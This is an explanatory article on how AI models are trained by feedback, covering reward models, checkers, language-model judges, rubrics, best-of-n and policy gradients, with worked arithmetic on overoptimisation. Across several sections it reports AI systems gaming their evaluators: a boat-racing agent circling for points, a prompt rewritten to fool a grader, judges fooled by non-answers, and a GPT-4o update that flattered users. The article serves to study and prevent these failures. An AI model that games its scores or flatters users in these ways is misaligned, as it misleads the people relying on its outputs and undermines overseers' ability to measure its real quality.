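# Training AI models by feedback: how scoring improves their outputs, and what happens when the evaluator fails

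## How training by feedback works

Training by feedback is a way to improve an AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. It is best known for its use on language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after they have learned to write by training on a huge body of text. Two common varieties are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

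A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word or fragment that could come next, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different replies, some much more likely than others. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

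In training by feedback, a model receives a prompt and writes several outputs, and an evaluator scores each one. An algorithm then changes the model's weights slightly to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The process repeats with the updated model and new prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes almost exactly this process for training the models in ChatGPT.

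The model in training is the *generator* (papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy). Whatever assigns the scores is the *evaluator*: a person, a program that tests the output, or another model that developers have trained to predict human judgements. The number it assigns is the *proxy score*, a proxy because it stands in for *true quality*, which is what the people who set up the training want. If π(y | x) is the probability that the generator answers prompt x with output y, the mean proxy score for that prompt is

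Σ π(y | x) · score(x, y), summed over all possible outputs y,

and true quality is the same sum with each output's real worth in place of its score. Training pushes up the sum that contains the scores. Real worth is seldom available as a number, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls it an idealisation that researchers approximate with independent tests or expert review. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the difficulty by letting one large evaluator play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller evaluators on its verdicts, optimised against the small ones, and could then read off both numbers for every output.

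The more familiar way to teach a model is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with ideal responses and raise the probability of those responses. OpenAI does this first and applies feedback afterwards. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, feedback can work even when nobody can produce the right answer, as long as a person or program can recognise it. Feedback can therefore improve a model beyond the best examples anyone has written for it (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*). Its weakness is that the generator must produce a good answer before the evaluator can reward it. If the right answer has probability 0.01, the generator needs a hundred attempts on average to find it once.

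In training by feedback, the generator learns from its own outputs, which change with each update, whereas a set of example answers stays the same throughout training. The evaluator may therefore end up grading kinds of output that its developers hadn't seen when they built it.

Ronald Williams published the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. It adjusts a model's weights in proportion to the scores the model's outputs earn, and Huang and colleagues describe it as the basis of the methods now in common use. For a long time the scores came mainly from games and simulators. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind then trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between pairs of video clips, and OpenAI extended the approach to summarising text and, with InstructGPT in 2022, to following instructions generally. Training by feedback is now routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*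 (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers. The worry about proxies is older than REINFORCE and goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, whose remark about monetary policy is now quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

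### Three replies, four rounds

Suppose a generator can give only three replies to the prompt "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mont Blanc?" It gives a vague reply ("lower than at sea level") with probability 0.90, a short reply ("about 85 °C") with probability 0.09, and a detailed reply, which derives a figure from the air pressure at that height, with probability 0.01. The evaluator scores the vague reply 0, the short one 1 and the detailed one 2, so the mean proxy score at the start is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.11.

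Each round multiplies each reply's probability by e (about 2.718) to the power of the reply's score, then divides the three results by their total so they add up to 1. In the first round, the vague reply stays at 0.90, the short reply rises to 0.245 and the detailed reply rises to 0.074. Dividing by their total, 1.219, gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. The mean score is now 0.32. It rises to 0.83 after the second round and 1.46 after the third, when the generator gives the detailed reply six times in ten.

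*Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) identifies this rule as the classical "multiplicative weights" update. There is a principled reason to use it. A developer may want to maximize the mean score while penalizing changes to the generator since the start of the round. The usual measure of such change is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which is the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over all replies with the new probabilities as weights.

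KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) · ln( new(y) / old(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that if β points are deducted from the score for each nat, multiplying every probability by e^(score/β) and rescaling gives the highest mean score after the deduction. The example uses β = 1. They also show that after K rounds each reply's starting probability has been multiplied by e^(K · score/β) before rescaling, and that the mean score never falls. Its rate of increase equals the variance of the scores, which is positive as long as the generator still gives replies that score differently.

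Suppose the detailed reply's derivation reads well but arrives at the wrong answer, 95 °C, so its true value is 0. The evaluator gave it a 2 because replies with derivations had usually been good. The short reply is still worth 1, and the vague reply is worth 0. The training run does not change, because the update uses only the proxy scores.

| Round | Vague reply | Short reply | Detailed reply | Proxy score | True quality | KL from start (nats) |
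|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 0.27 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.14 | 3.67 |

The proxy score climbs in every round, but true quality more than triples in two rounds and then loses most of that gain. A reply gains probability only while its score is above the current mean. The mean starts at 0.11, so the short reply and the detailed reply both gain probability at the expense of the vague one. For two rounds the flawed evaluator improves quality, because it correctly scores the short reply above the vague one. Partway through the third round the mean passes 1, which puts the short reply below average, and it too loses probability to the detailed reply. If the rounds continued, the detailed reply would end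 up with all the probability. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on training image generators, describes the same effect: repeated updates concentrate probability on the top-scoring outputs, which can amplify the evaluator's mistakes if it is imperfect.

If the evaluator instead correctly scores the detailed reply 0, with the same starting model and arithmetic, true quality rises from 0.09 to 0.21, 0.42, 0.67 and then 0.84 over four rounds. After one round, true quality is 0.21 with the sound evaluator and 0.20 with the faulty one, a gap that nobody would notice in practice. After four rounds, the generator trained with the sound evaluator gives the correct temperature 84% of the time, while the other gives a fluent wrong answer 84% of the time.

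The KL column would contain the same numbers whether the detailed reply was excellent or poor, because it measures how far the generator has moved but not in what direction. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model raise the KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

The effect of an evaluator's error depends on which outputs it favours. If the evaluator gave every reply 5 points too many, each probability would pick up the same extra factor of e^5, the rescaling would remove it, and training would proceed exactly as before. Wahi uses a constant error of this kind to show that a miscalibrated score can be harmless. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four courses that true quality can take as optimisation gets stronger: steady improvement,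 a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the outset. The paper is about selecting among finished outputs, but the three replies can produce the same patterns. For example, if the question had no definite answer, so that only the vague reply was right, the scores in the table would make true quality decline from the outset, from 0.90 to 0.74, 0.43, 0.13 and 0.03.

The example updates the probabilities of all replies at once. A real model has far too many possible replies for that, so real training works from samples. With eight samples per prompt, the chance that the detailed reply appears at least once is about 8% at the starting probabilities and about 91% at those of round 2. A rare reply, whether brilliant or bogus, can therefore go unrewarded for some time and then quickly become common once the generator has produced it a few times.

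### Overoptimisation and overfitting

After round 2, further optimisation against the evaluator damages what the evaluator was supposed to measure, which Gao and colleagues call *overoptimisation*. By Wahi's test, a training run shows overoptimisation between two points if the proxy score went up while an independent assessment of quality went down. The run meets this test from round 2 to round 4 but not in the first two rounds, although the evaluator's mistake was present throughout.

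Overoptimisation is easily confused with overfitting. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes the two. A model overfits when it memorises its training examples, so it does well on them but badly, by the same measure, on data held back from training. An overoptimised model has become better at earning the score on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is the wrong thing to optimise.

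The usual check for overfitting therefore misses overoptimisation. Suppose the developers of the boiling-water model hold back a hundred questions about other mountains and run the generator on them after round 4. It will probably answer with more fluent derivations, and the evaluator will give those 2 points each, so the results will seem to confirm the progress. More training prompts would not help either. The developers need to check the answers independently of the evaluator, if necessary by measuring the boiling point with a thermometer.

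The two failures can be linked, since an evaluator can overfit the examples it learned from, and Lambert includes this among the possible sources of overoptimisation. He describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preference judgements in half, trained one evaluator on each half, and optimised a generator against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains in that evaluator's scores stopped carrying over to the other's. This comparison catches mistakes specific to one half of the data. If the human judges had generally favoured long answers, both evaluators would have learned the same bias, and their scores would have continued to agree.

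Even an evaluator that does well on held-back judgements may fail later, because those judgements concern the sort of output the generator used to write. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between how well the evaluator predicts preferences on the outputs it learned from and how well it does so on the outputs that optimisation produces. In the example, the evaluator has an error that affects one reply in a hundred at the start and 84 in a hundred by round 4, although the evaluator itself has not changed.

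*Reward hacking* is a broader term for raising the proxy score through behaviour that does not serve the task, whether or not quality falls. Wahi reports a case from a working system in which an automatic procedure rewrote one model's instructions to improve the grades its explanations received from another model. One rewrite raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the grader scored highly, but the model's precision at finding defects, which was its task, did not change.

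Training by feedback sometimes makes a publicly released model behave worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training scores. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, the model had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had reported that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it. Its account includes no measurements of quality during training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether quality rose to a peak before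 falling, as it did at round 2, or fell from the start.

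## Choosing and building the evaluator

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people think the aim is to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect success in the race and trained the agent to maximise them. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

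DeepMind (2020) traces the failure to reward shaping, which means giving an agent points on the way to a goal because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. Such points can change which strategy scores highest, unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each reward equals the change in some fixed measure of the agent's situation. For example, a boat that gained a point for every metre forward along the course and lost one for every metre back would gain nothing by going in circles. The CoastRunners boat could score by circling because the targets gave points again on every lap.

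The CoastRunners score is a hand-written reward, a formula that a person writes and a program computes. Computing it takes almost no compute, but the designer has to foresee every way of earning it, and for many aims nobody knows what formula to write. Developers of language models mostly use other evaluators. A checker tests an output against a reference answer or a set of test cases. A judge is a language model that grades the output, often against a written rubric. A reward model predicts how people would rate the output.

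| Evaluator | Main cost | What it can score | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | Design effort; almost nothing per output | Anything a program can measure, such as points in a game | Rewards behaviour that the designer did not foresee |
| Checker | A reference answer or tests for every task; very little per output | Tasks with a testable result, mainly maths and code | Answer matching rejects right answers; tests accept wrong programs |
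| Judge with a rubric | Writing the criteria; running a language model on every output | Almost any written output | Credits outputs that do not meet the criteria |
| Reward model | Thousands of human comparisons; one run of a model per output | Anything that people can compare | Misjudges outputs unlike those that people compared |

### Learning a score from comparisons

OpenAI's post suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the post, was part of the team that published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The team used human feedback to train agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. Agents like these practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, far longer than anyone can watch, so the team asked people about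 less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and trained a reward model to score the rest.

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each. They picked the better clip, called the pair a tie, or said they could not compare the two. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. The team asked for choices instead of scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when choosing.

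To turn choices into scores, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Developers build a reward model for text in much the same way. They take a prompt, have the generator write two replies, ask a person which is better, and repeat this for thousands of prompts. They then take a copy of a trained language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. Suppose this new model gives reply A a score of 2.0 and reply B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives A a 0.82 probability of winning. The *log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's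 choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.82 = 0.20. If the person chose B, even by mistake, it is −ln 0.18 = 1.70. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average loss over all the comparisons.

A surprising label has more influence than an expected one. The slope of the loss equals the probability the model gave to the option the person rejected. If the model gave A a probability of 0.82, a vote for A widens the score gap with a force of 0.18, while a vote for B narrows it with a force of 0.82. One wrong label therefore outweighs four right ones on the same pair. Christiano and colleagues limited this influence by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This assumption caps the loss from any single label at about 3.0, whereas a reversed label on two clips 6 points apart would otherwise produce a loss of 6.0.

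The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the same choice equally well, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers set it afterwards. The formula also gives probabilities for comparisons that nobody made. If a third reply, C, scores −1.0, then B beats C with probability 0.82 and A beats C with probability 0.95.

The size of a score gap reflects how reliably people choose A over B, which may differ from how much better they think A is. If 82 people in 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is 1.5, whether they care a lot or a little. If all 100 choose A, the fit keeps improving as the gap grows, even if each person only slightly prefers A. In training, a larger gap shifts more probability from one output to the other. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues point out in *ResponseRank* (2025) that a choice between two outputs shows which one a person prefers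 but not how strongly, so ordinary Bradley–Terry training has to infer the strength from how the choices on many different pairs fit together. Their method also uses indirect signs of strength, such as how quickly a person answered. On artificial data with simulated response times, it matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues trained robots with 700 human comparisons per task, and the robots did almost as well as robots trained on the tasks' real reward functions. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The agents improved on most games, but in Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained the same way on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards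 overtaking another car. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

The team also tested a reward model that learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on endlessly. A program made the comparisons in this test using the game's real score, so mislabelling cannot explain the result. The reward model had learned from clips of the agent's early, unskilled play and captured only part of what the real score rewards. As the agent improved, its play became less like those clips, and the reward model received no new comparisons to correct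 it. The team concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. An earlier attempt had produced summaries that the paid labellers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. This time the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often the two groups agreed. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. When experts disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons, even a very good reward model will mispredict many individual choices.

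The team collected 64,832 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them with the Bradley–Terry loss, and trained generators to score well on it. They subtracted a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model, partly to keep the generator's summaries similar to those the reward model had learned from. People preferred the summaries of a generator with 1.3 billion weights to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

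Some of the improvement came from length, because the trained generators wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for the feedback-trained summaries by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred those of the largest generator, with 6.7 billion weights, about 65% of the time.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to rules

A reward model can score almost anything that people can compare, but it needs a steady supply of comparisons, and its scores are still only predictions of how people would judge. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, chose not to use one to train the reasoning of its R1 model, released in January 2025. For maths, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer. For programming, the company ran the model's code against test cases. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the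 required format.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for tasks with reference answers. Such a model may be open to reward hacking in a long, large training run, and retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the process. The company did use reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no reference answer exists.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit R1 with popularising rule-based rewards and consider the choice sound. They argue that, for the same overall error, accepting wrong answers harms training more than rejecting right ones, and that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting right ones. They also note that many researchers went further and treated the rules as exact.

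### How often checkers are wrong

A maths checker extracts the final answer from a model's output, standardises its format and compares it with the reference. It can still reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as 12/36 when the reference is 1/3 (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*).

The survey reports that such checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. The figures come from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, who ran three widely used checkers on a language model's answers to questions from four maths training sets. They used GPT-4o to decide which answers were right, after confirming on 1,000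 examples that it nearly always agreed with human annotators. Two of the checkers had average recalls of 0.92 and 0.93 across the four sets. The third, which relied mainly on matching strings of characters, averaged 0.86, and its recall fell to 0.78 on the hardest set.

One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Another contained a written-out formula where the reference used combination notation. Recall was lower for answers from stronger models, which the paper attributes to the harder questions that only those models can solve. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall was between 0.35 and 0.58. A checker that worked well when it was chosen can therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as the generator improves or when developers add a new subject.

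In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a popular checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. They counted an answer as right only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. The main causes of the wrong rejections were everyday words in an answer or its reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation.

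This result is compatible with a recall of around 0.9 because the result is a share of rejected answers, and a good generator produces few wrong answers to reject. Suppose 850 of 1,000 answers are right and the checker accepts 89% of them, a recall of 0.89. It rejects about 94 right answers along with the 150 wrong ones, so 38% of its rejections are mistakes.

Much of the error comes from settings that developers could change. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four commonly used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of them, and in one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on the kinds of answer it was supposed to handle. Xin chose the rewrites to probe the checkers,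 so these percentages don't measure how often a generator would write answers in those forms. One checker also made the opposite error, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

Tests for computer programs usually err by accepting incorrect programs. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on an untested input. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened when two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, wrote programs for three sets of coding problems. Among the programs that passed the public tests supplied with each problem, about 20% were wrong on CodeContests, about 25% on LiveCodeBench and about 65% on TACO.

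The TACO tests were about as strict as the LiveCodeBench tests, catching 87.9% of the smaller model's wrong programs. But the problems were too hard for the model, and the figures imply that only about 6% of its programs were correct. Out of 1,000 programs, the tests would pass all 62 correct ones and 113 of the 938 wrong ones. A checker that rewards mostly correct programs on easy problems can therefore reward mostly wrong ones on hard problems.

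Gupta and Joshi argue that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it tests and who wrote it. They cite an audit of tests for code, which usually err by accepting wrong programs. In this case, a language model wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. Writing more tests by conventional means does help. When researchers made the test set for HumanEval, a collection of programming exercises, 80 times larger, it caught more wrong programs, and measured success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%.

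Even a mathematical proof checker can't rule out wrong answers. The proof-checking language Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the meaning of the original question. The survey describes a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

### Language models as judges

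A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, so developers often use one as a judge to recheck answers that a rule has rejected. When Huang and Zeng's team added a small judge, recall rose by about 3 percentage points and precision stayed around 0.98, but training took 25.7% longer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judge that Xu and Li's team built for the same purpose adds only about 6% to the time of each training step.

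A judge that grades every answer on its own can be much less reliable. The survey cites figures from Cai and colleagues for MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. One language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. At the judge's error rates, if only one answer in ten were right, it would accept 302 wrong answers and 84 right ones out of every 1,000.

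The 33.6% comes from one judge on one set of problems, and others have done far worse. When Xu and colleagues asked the two Qwen3 models to look for errors in their own answers to olympiad problems, the models flagged only 12.5% and 8.8% of the wrong ones. About 96% of the answers they flagged were wrong. The few rejections from such a judge can be trusted, but its approval is very little evidence that an answer is correct.

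Some judges also accept text that contains no answer. Huang and colleagues paired 471 maths questions with thirteen kinds of non-answer, including gibberish and lone symbols such as an opening brace. A small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accepted 44.4% of the lone symbols and 77.9% of the most successful kind of non-answer. Larger models generally did better, but the 72-billion-weight maths model still accepted 37.8% of that most successful kind, while the general-purpose model of the same size accepted none.

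Judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. The larger version of xVerify, a judge of this type, accepted at most 1.1% of the main kinds of non-answer. The researchers suggest that misleading text can steer a judge's reasoning before it reaches a verdict, and that training on plain right-or-wrong verdicts teaches a judge to ignore superficial features. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this weakness because people rarely answer a maths problem with a single brace, but a generator in training may well do so.

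### Rubrics for tasks without a right answer

Maths and code have reference answers or tests, but medical advice, scientific explanations and most other writing do not. Rubrics let developers extend RLVR to these subjects by dividing quality into criteria that a judge can assess separately. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and take away 4 for inventing a dose of medicine. A reply that tells the person to call an ambulance but invents a dose earns 1 point out of a possible 8, a score of 0.125. If the judge wrongly credits it with asking about symptoms, the score rises to 0.5.

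The approach spread quickly. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues proposed using rubrics as rewards in subjects without checkable answers, and Viswanathan and colleagues trained models against checklists. By autumn 2026, Gupta and Joshi drew on further studies that used rubrics to guide training, tested how well judges apply them or examined how generators exploit them. Rubrics can take a lot of computation because they require many verdicts. If a judge considers each criterion separately, scoring eight outputs for one prompt against a twenty-item rubric takes 160 verdicts.

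Rubric judges, like judges of maths answers, tend to be too lenient. The survey cites a comparison of a weak judge with a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the weak judge credited 10.3% of the criteria that the reply had not met and missed 6.8% of those it had met. On science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. Another study tested 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Their scores ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, on a measure where random guessing gets 50%.

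The rubric can also be wrong even if the judge applies it perfectly, just as the CoastRunners points were wrong even though the game added them up correctly. According to the survey, Gunjal and colleagues found that generators trained on rubrics written with a reference answer to consult scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, while those trained on rubrics written without one scored 32.0.

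A more accurate evaluator does not always produce a better generator. Gupta and Joshi report that the checklist judge used by Viswanathan and colleagues was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of whether an evaluator picks the better of two replies. Generators trained with the checklist judge were still better than those trained with the reward models.

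## How scores change the generator

The simplest way to use an evaluator's scores, *best-of-n*, involves no training. The generator produces n outputs for the same prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The other methods change the generator's weights so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often on the first attempt.

### Best-of-n

The boiling-water generator's vague, short and detailed replies start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and score 0, 1 and 2. If n is 8, the user gets the vague reply only when all eight outputs are vague, which has a probability of 0.90^8, or 0.43. The user gets the detailed reply if at least one output is detailed, which has a probability of 0.08, and the short reply with the remaining probability of 0.49. Drawing eight outputs instead of one raises the mean proxy score from 0.11 to 0.65 without changing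 the model.

The drawback is having to generate eight outputs to get one. Returns also diminish quickly. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best of n outputs outscores a single ordinary output at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 94% for n = 16 and 99.6% for n = 256, so sixteen times the computing raises it by less than six percentage points.

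Selection changes the probability that a user sees each output, so best-of-n has a KL divergence from the original generator even though no weight has moved. The standard formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from each output's rank u, the share of the generator's outputs that score below it. A randomly drawn output is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n outputs do, which has probability u^n, so selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among selected outputs, or ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

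For n = 16 the result is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, and for n = 256 it is 5.55 − 1.00 = 4.55 nats.

The formula is exact if no two outputs ever share a rank, which would require infinitely many possible outputs and no tied scores. For a real language model, it is an upper bound. Other researchers had treated it as exact for years before Beirami and colleagues showed this. They also showed that, without ties, the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the generator's most likely output. If that probability is one in a million, as it might be for a long reply, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats.

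The formula can give far too high a value when replies are short. For the boiling-water generator at n = 8, it gives 1.20 nats, but the true value is 0.68 because most of the eight draws repeat the vague reply. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the good output's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses a different method to show that the formula is an upper bound, and derives similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

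Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They raised n as high as 60,000, but best-of-n still reached a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the starting model. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence for a comparable improvement. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas that of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. Two generators with the same KL divergence may therefore have been optimised by very different amounts.

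### Fine-tuning on the best outputs

A developer can avoid generating n outputs for every request by training the generator to imitate the selected ones. The generator produces several outputs for each of many thousands of prompts, and the evaluator scores them. The developer then uses the best output for each prompt, or every output that scores above a threshold, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Researchers usually call this rejection sampling. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 models on best-of-n outputs.

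The method needs no software beyond what developers already use for supervised fine-tuning. The evaluator can be slow because scoring finishes before training starts. People can also check the selected outputs for obvious mistakes.

It also discards much of the information in the scores. Suppose the developer of the boiling-water model keeps every reply that scores at least 1. A generator that imitates this set perfectly will give the short reply 90% of the time and the detailed one 10%, the same ratio as before. Training has removed the vague reply but has not made the higher-scoring detailed reply more common relative to the short one. Keeping only replies that score 2 would fix this, but the developer would have to throw away 99 outputs in 100.

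### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning can use every score, including the low ones. Its basic tool is the *policy gradient*. A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the model's weights changes, so moving the weights a small step along the gradient increases that quantity fastest.

Let p(y) be the probability that the generator gives output y to some prompt, and let r(y) be the score of that output. The mean score is

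J = Σ p(y) · r(y).

The scores stay fixed when the weights change, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient, written ∇:

∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇p(y).

The sum has too many terms to compute, so it has to become something that a developer can estimate from samples. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ln p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y), which means that ∇p(y) = p(y) · ∇ln p(y). Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ p(y) · r(y) · ∇ln p(y).

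Each term is now weighted by p(y), so the sum is an average over the generator's own outputs. A developer can estimate it by drawing a few outputs, multiplying the gradient of each one's log probability by its score, and averaging the results. This method is called REINFORCE. The log probability of an output is the sum of the log probabilities of its *tokens* (its words and word fragments), which the model computes anyway. The calculation doesn't use the evaluator's gradient, so the evaluator can be a person or a set of unit tests as well as a neural network.

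### Why a baseline reduces noise

A developer can subtract a fixed number b, the *baseline*, from every score without changing the average update. The subtraction adds −b · Σ p(y) · ∇ln p(y), which equals −b · Σ ∇p(y). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0 and the added term is 0.

The updates from individual samples do change, often greatly. Suppose a generator has two replies, scoring 101 and 100, and gives each half the time. A single weight controls the log odds of the better reply. Raising that weight increases the better reply's log probability at a rate of 0.5 and lowers the worse reply's at the same rate.

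Without a baseline, the better reply produces an update of 101 × 0.5 = 50.5 and the worse one produces 100 × (−0.5) = −50. These average to 0.25, the correct update, but each sample's update is about 200 times too large, and half of the samples push the wrong way. Averaging roughly 40,000 samples would reduce the random error to the size of the average update.

With a baseline of 100.5, the better reply produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the worse one produces (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every sample gives exactly the right update. Without a baseline, the 100 points that both replies receive add noise, because they make whichever reply is sampled more likely, regardless of which is better. A baseline reduces noise in a real model for the same reason, but a real model has too many outputs and weights for the noise to vanish completely.

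If an evaluator gives every output 5 points too many, the extra points don't change the average update to the generator. But they add noise when training estimates that update from samples, unless subtracting a baseline removes them.

The score minus the baseline is the *advantage*. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Lambert describes a simple baseline for when the generator writes several outputs per prompt. Each output's baseline is the average score of the other outputs for that prompt. The average excludes the output's own score because the proof above requires a baseline that does not depend on the output it is applied to.

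### PPO

The policy gradient is an average over outputs from the current generator. Each update changes the generator, so strictly speaking the developer must discard the batch and generate a new one. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets the developer use the same batch for more than one update. Lambert describes one to four updates per batch as common practice.

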